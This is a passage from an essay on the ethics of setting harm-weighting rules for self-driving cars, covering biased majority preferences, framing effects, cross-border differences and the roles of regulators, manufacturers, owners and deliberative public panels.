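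That is a good reason not to quote "ten to one" as a model's settled view of human worth, but it doesn't make the finding harmless. If an assistant helps a relief agency choose between two towns, a preference that depends on the wording of the request is arguably worse than a stable one, because nobody can predict whom it will disadvantage. Developers can reduce the danger by removing nationality from the request where it is irrelevant to need, and by checking whether the recommendation changes when they swap the towns' names.

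### When most people prefer an unfair rule

The best argument for using public preferences is that people have to live with the result. If a self-driving car's behaviour outrages them, they may refuse to ride in it or demand a ban. Philosophers also disagree about the weights, so an expert who overrules the public can't appeal to settled knowledge.

Public acceptance of a rule is a poor test of whether the rule is fair. Suppose 80 out of 100 voters mostly ride and 20 mostly walk. A rule lowers each rider's chance of injury by 1 in a million a year and raises each walker's by 10 in a million. If everyone votes for their own safety, the rule wins by 80 to 20, although it adds more than twice as much danger as it removes. Asking more people, or asking them more carefully, would confirm the same result.

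Acceptance can also change for reasons unrelated to who gets hurt. In two further experiments, Mayer found that people judged an action less morally justifiable when an automated car did it than when a human driver did the same thing with the same consequences. Presenting the car as more humanlike narrowed the difference. A manufacturer could therefore make its car's decisions more acceptable without making anyone safer.

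Preferences are still useful evidence if designers ask who holds them. When both the people a rule would save and those who imagine being its victim support it, as many did for saving five people over one, the rule passes something like the test of being justifiable to the person who does worst. Support that comes mainly from those who gain shows little more than their self-interest. Surveys should therefore report answers separately for people who mostly drive, cycle or walk, instead of giving a single average.

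### Regulators, makers, owners and the public

Manufacturers know best what their cars can detect and how a weight affects a manoeuvre. But they also have a commercial reason to favour their customers. They should have to calculate and publish the effects of different weights, but they should not make the final decision about which weights to use.

Car owners have an even weaker claim to set the weights. Choosing a gentler ride or a slower route mainly affects the person who chooses it, but a control that moves danger onto others, like the ethical knob, lets one party to a conflict decide the outcome.

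Regulators can bind every manufacturer at once, which removes the commercial penalty for treating outsiders fairly. Germany and the European Union have already used this power to exclude personal characteristics. Legislators can set limits that an inspector can test, such as a maximum ratio between the weights of any two road users, but they can't sensibly write the exponent of a maximin term into law. Because legislators answer to voters, the limits they set can still reflect the majority's bias, though constitutional rights offer some protection.

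Within such limits, public deliberation is a better way to choose the weights than a quick survey. A panel drawn by lot could hear from engineers, crash victims and people who can't drive, see what each set of weights does in a range of cases, and give reasons for its choice. Members would have to hear a blind pedestrian's objection before they could outvote it. The panel would need a larger share of pedestrians and cyclists than is found among car buyers, and someone to speak for children. But a small group can follow its most confident member, and whoever picks the cases can steer the outcome.

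Gros and colleagues plan something similar on a larger scale. They want to show people a car's simulated decisions and the reasons for them, then revise the weights when people disagree. This would catch results that nobody could spot from a list of coefficients, such as a lawful death counting as better than an unlawful injury. Their scheme also covers legal oversight and experience on the road. However, every revision moves some danger from one group to another. A software update that makes cyclists 5% less safe deserves at least as much public notice as a change in the speed limit, and cyclists should hear about it before it is installed.

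Gros and colleagues would also let countries derive their own weights. This respects differences between societies, but a car may drive from the Netherlands into Germany. If the Dutch weights included age, the car would have to stop using age at the border, and an old man on the German side would be safer than one on the Dutch side. National weights are easier to defend for questions such as how much delay to accept to give cyclists more room than for whose life counts more.
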